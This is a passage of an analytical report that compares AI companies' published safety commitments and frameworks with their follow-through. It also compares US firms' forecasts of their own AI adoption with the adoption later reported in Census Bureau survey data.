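| Red-team for all the listed risks | 2 |
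| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies have a commercial reason to describe what their models can do, and all 16 did so. They have less reason to publish evidence of measures that cost money and attract no customers. Protecting model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores fit 17%. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws had the second-lowest average, at 34%.

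The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is misleading. Fourteen companies received full scores, but eight of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Leaving this promise out for those eight would lower the overall average to about 50%. But some companies that largely do not develop models scored zero for protecting model weights, which pulls the average down. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some commitments did not suit every company that signed.

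Scores based on public documents can also be too low or too high. The companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company could protect its model weights well and still score zero because it kept the details secret. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports, and gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that undermined that step. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

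The companies' replies were somewhat more favourable. In 2024 MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, the article found more progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on sharing information, third-party reporting and public reporting. Companies choose what to include both in replies to journalists and in their published documents, so the two are not independent evidence.

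The 53% does not measure how often promises led to action, although it is close to the rate at which people act on their intentions. The companies may already have been doing some of these things before they signed, and nobody scored them in early 2023. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better.

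### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks that set out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep the risks below its thresholds.

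Signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). The last signatories to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) were added on 7 February, three days before the summit. By May 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). The total was the same in November, nine months after the deadline, and eight of the 20 signatories had not published one.

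METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what those eight had done:

- 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published no framework.
- IBM had summarised its existing rules for AI without a framework for severe risks.
- Samsung had published a framework, but only for AI that runs on its devices.

Therefore, 60% of the signatories kept the promise, or 70% if IBM's and Samsung's documents count. None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI) had published a framework, although 17 Chinese developers made a separate set of voluntary safety commitments in 2024.

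Even 60% may overstate the effect of the promise. Companies began publishing such frameworks in September 2023, and OpenAI's came out that December, five months before the Seoul summit. If three of the 12 had already published one when they signed, only nine of the other 17 signers (53%) published one afterward.

A published framework may also commit a company to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Scores were low, which the researchers say may be natural in such a young field. A more serious problem for forecasters is that the wording was often too vague to predict what a company would decide or to tell whether it had kept its word.

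Companies may not follow their safety frameworks, and outsiders often cannot tell whether they do. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promised to commission third-party reviews of their compliance. These reviews would measure adoption better than a score based on documents the companies chose to publish, if the reviewers can see internal records and publish what they find.

Companies can weaken these promises without openly breaking them. They set their own thresholds, so a company that raises one can release a model that its earlier framework would have ruled out. When the Paris deadline arrived, one critic complained that some new frameworks had disclaimers that would let companies abandon their promises if competitors did worse or if commercial interests required it. A forecaster has to keep a dated copy of each version to notice such changes.

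Legislation may make it harder for companies to weaken their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly require companies to report on these frameworks, and under a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories would adopt a framework, implement it and make it available to the EU's AI Office. A company that has to report to a regulator has a stronger reason to keep its framework up to date, but the regulator still has to judge whether the company follows it.

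### A pledge with a date

A promise that names one action and one date is easier to check. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model act as its developers intend). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said smaller-scale research would continue.

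In January, only Anthropic and those it gives access to will be able to see whether it waited to start the training run. A January start would confirm the date, but not that Anthropic would otherwise have started six weeks earlier. Outsiders could check that only against internal plans made before the announcement. The forecast is safer than one about the Seoul promises because Anthropic's leaders are unlikely to change in a few weeks, though a rival's release in December could still tempt the company to start early.

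### Businesses' plans to use AI

Government surveys of AI use provide a long record of organisations stating a plan and later reporting what they did, although using AI is not a precaution. Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has asked firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they think they will use it in the next six months. Each two-week wave goes to about 200,000 businesses. The answers about current use are self-reported.

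The table compares the share of firms that expected to use AI with the share that reported using it about six months later. The figures for the first wave come from the Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023), and those for February 2024 come from Bonney, Breaux and colleagues' *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024). The Goldman Sachs figures for late 2024 come from PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs*. The 2025 figures come from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The 2026 figures come from TechInformed, Fortune (2026), Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

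| When firms answered | Used AI | Expected to use it within six months | Used it about six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.8% | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| Early 2025 | About 6% | About 9% | About 9% |
| September 2025 | About 10% | About 14% | Not comparable |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | 22% | Just over 21% |
| March 2026 | Under 19% | 22.3% | 24.6% |
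| Latest wave, reported December 2026 | 25.0% | 28.2% | Due in 2027 |

The September 2025 forecast cannot be checked because the Census Bureau changed its question in November. The old question covered AI used "in producing goods or services", which excluded firms that used AI only for marketing or accounts. The new question covers AI used in "any of its business functions". Reported use rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November, according to Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Comparing the 14% forecast with the figure for March 2026 would wrongly suggest that firms had been far too cautious.

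No single correction can make answers to the two questions comparable because, according to Allen, the change of question raised reported use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing.

In the waves that can be compared, firms predicted much better than the individuals in most of the earlier cases. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared firms' expected and actual use of AI from 2023 to 2026. Firms first overestimated their use, then underestimated it, and more recently came close. On average, their predictions were within two percentage points of actual use, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. A two-point error is small when 20% of firms use AI, but it is a third of the total when only 6% do.

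Accuracy also depends on whether a forecaster predicts the total number of users or the increase. If all the current users in the winter of 2025–26 expected to continue, they made up 18 of every 22 firms that expected to use AI. Predicting that these firms would still be users was easy, but predicting how many other firms would start using AI was harder.

Predictions of the increase were much less reliable. In September 2023 firms expected a rise of 2.7 percentage points and reported 1.6. In February 2024 they expected 1.2 and reported about 0.5. From March 2026 they expected about 3.5 and reported nearly 6. A planner who halved the expected increase in 2026, based on the first two waves, would have forecast less than a third of the actual increase.

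Highfill and Samuels suggest that firms may be learning to predict their own AI use, but the error grew again in autumn 2026, when use was 2.3 points above the forecast. Since early 2025 firms have expected a rise of about three or four points each time, so their accuracy may depend partly on whether AI spreads at that pace.

Firms' expectations contain some information about future AI use. Goldschlag found that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, about six months before growth in actual use sped up. Expectations were also closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change in four of the five comparable waves in the table. The exception was February 2024, when expectations were 0.7 points too high and a forecast of no change would have been about 0.5 points too low.

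Forecasts for individual industries are less reliable. In late 2025, firms in finance and professional services underestimated how much their use would grow by the following spring, according to TechInformed. Some of the variation between industries is probably chance, since Goldschlag puts the standard error of the industry figures at one to three points.

Large businesses will provide a better test in 2027. Lichtenberg reports that more than half of establishments with over 250 employees expect to be using AI within six months. About 41% of firms that size used it in October 2026, averaged over six surveys (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The two figures may not cover exactly the same businesses, but they imply a rise of about ten percentage points in a few months, three times the increase that firms as a whole expect.

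### What the totals leave out

All these comparisons use national or industry shares, so they do not show whether the firms that planned to adopt AI were the ones that did. Suppose that 18 of 100 firms use AI, those 18 and four others expect to be using it in six months, and 21 are using it six months later. Perhaps all 18 continued and three of the four others started, so 75% of the firms planning to adopt AI did so. Or perhaps two of the 18 stopped, one of the four started, and four firms that had expected not to use AI also started, in which case the rate is 25%.

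The Census Bureau could distinguish these cases by comparing each firm's answers over time. It sends each firm in the sample four or five questionnaires a year, 12 weeks apart, so the third arrives 24 weeks after the first, close to the six months in the question. However, only about 16% of firms responded in the period that Bonney and colleagues studied, and firms that answer repeatedly may differ from the rest.

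Newspaper readers can also misunderstand the forecast. Lichtenberg writes that 25.0% of establishments use AI and "another 28.2%" expect to use it within six months. The 28.2% includes firms that already use AI, because the question asks whether a firm will be using it. The expected increase is therefore only 3.2 points, and adding the two figures to get 53% would be a mistake.

Estimates of adoption depend even more on whether they count firms or workers. Allen compares three surveys, which found that in late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. The figures probably differ largely because most firms are small, while the largest firms employ most workers and are the most likely to use AI. Respondents also differ in how much they know about their firm's AI use. About one in ten respondents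 to the Census survey in late 2025 did not know whether their firm used AI, and executives may feel pressure to report that theirs does.

A firm that adopts AI as planned may not get the results it wanted. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons firms gave for adopting AI in 2016–18 with later data on their industries. Productivity grew relatively faster in industries where more firms had wanted to expand their range of products, but labour's contribution to output did not reliably fall in those where more firms had wanted to automate work. The data cover whole industries, so individual firms may have achieved what they intended.

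### Plans for safeguards

Forecasts of AI use do not show whether firms will adopt safeguards against its risks. A firm can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but training staff, controlling what data they enter and checking outputs take longer and show no immediate return. The Census Bureau added more questions on AI in November 2025. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes questions on 15 business functions, operational changes such as training and new technology, and the reasons some firms do not use AI, but mentions none about which risks a firm plans to address or which safeguards it has.

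Managers may also be unaware of some of the AI use that safeguards would need to cover. In the winter of 2025–26, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms said they used it in a business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers sometimes used AI where their firm had not formally adopted it. Allen cites early workplace surveys in which some employees used AI without their managers' knowledge or approval. A manager could truthfully report that every approved tool has a safeguard while staff paste customer records into an unapproved one.

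To measure how often firms adopt the safeguards they plan, researchers would have to survey the same firms more than once. They could ask each firm which risks it means to address and which protections it already has, then ask six months later what it has added. Surveying a different sample each time could mislead. If 40% of firms in the first sample plan to check AI output for errors and 40% in the second report doing so six months later, every planner may have followed through, or 40% may already have been checking and no planner started. Since firms may overstate their precautions as people do, auditors would also need to inspect settings and records at a random sample of the firms that report a safeguard.
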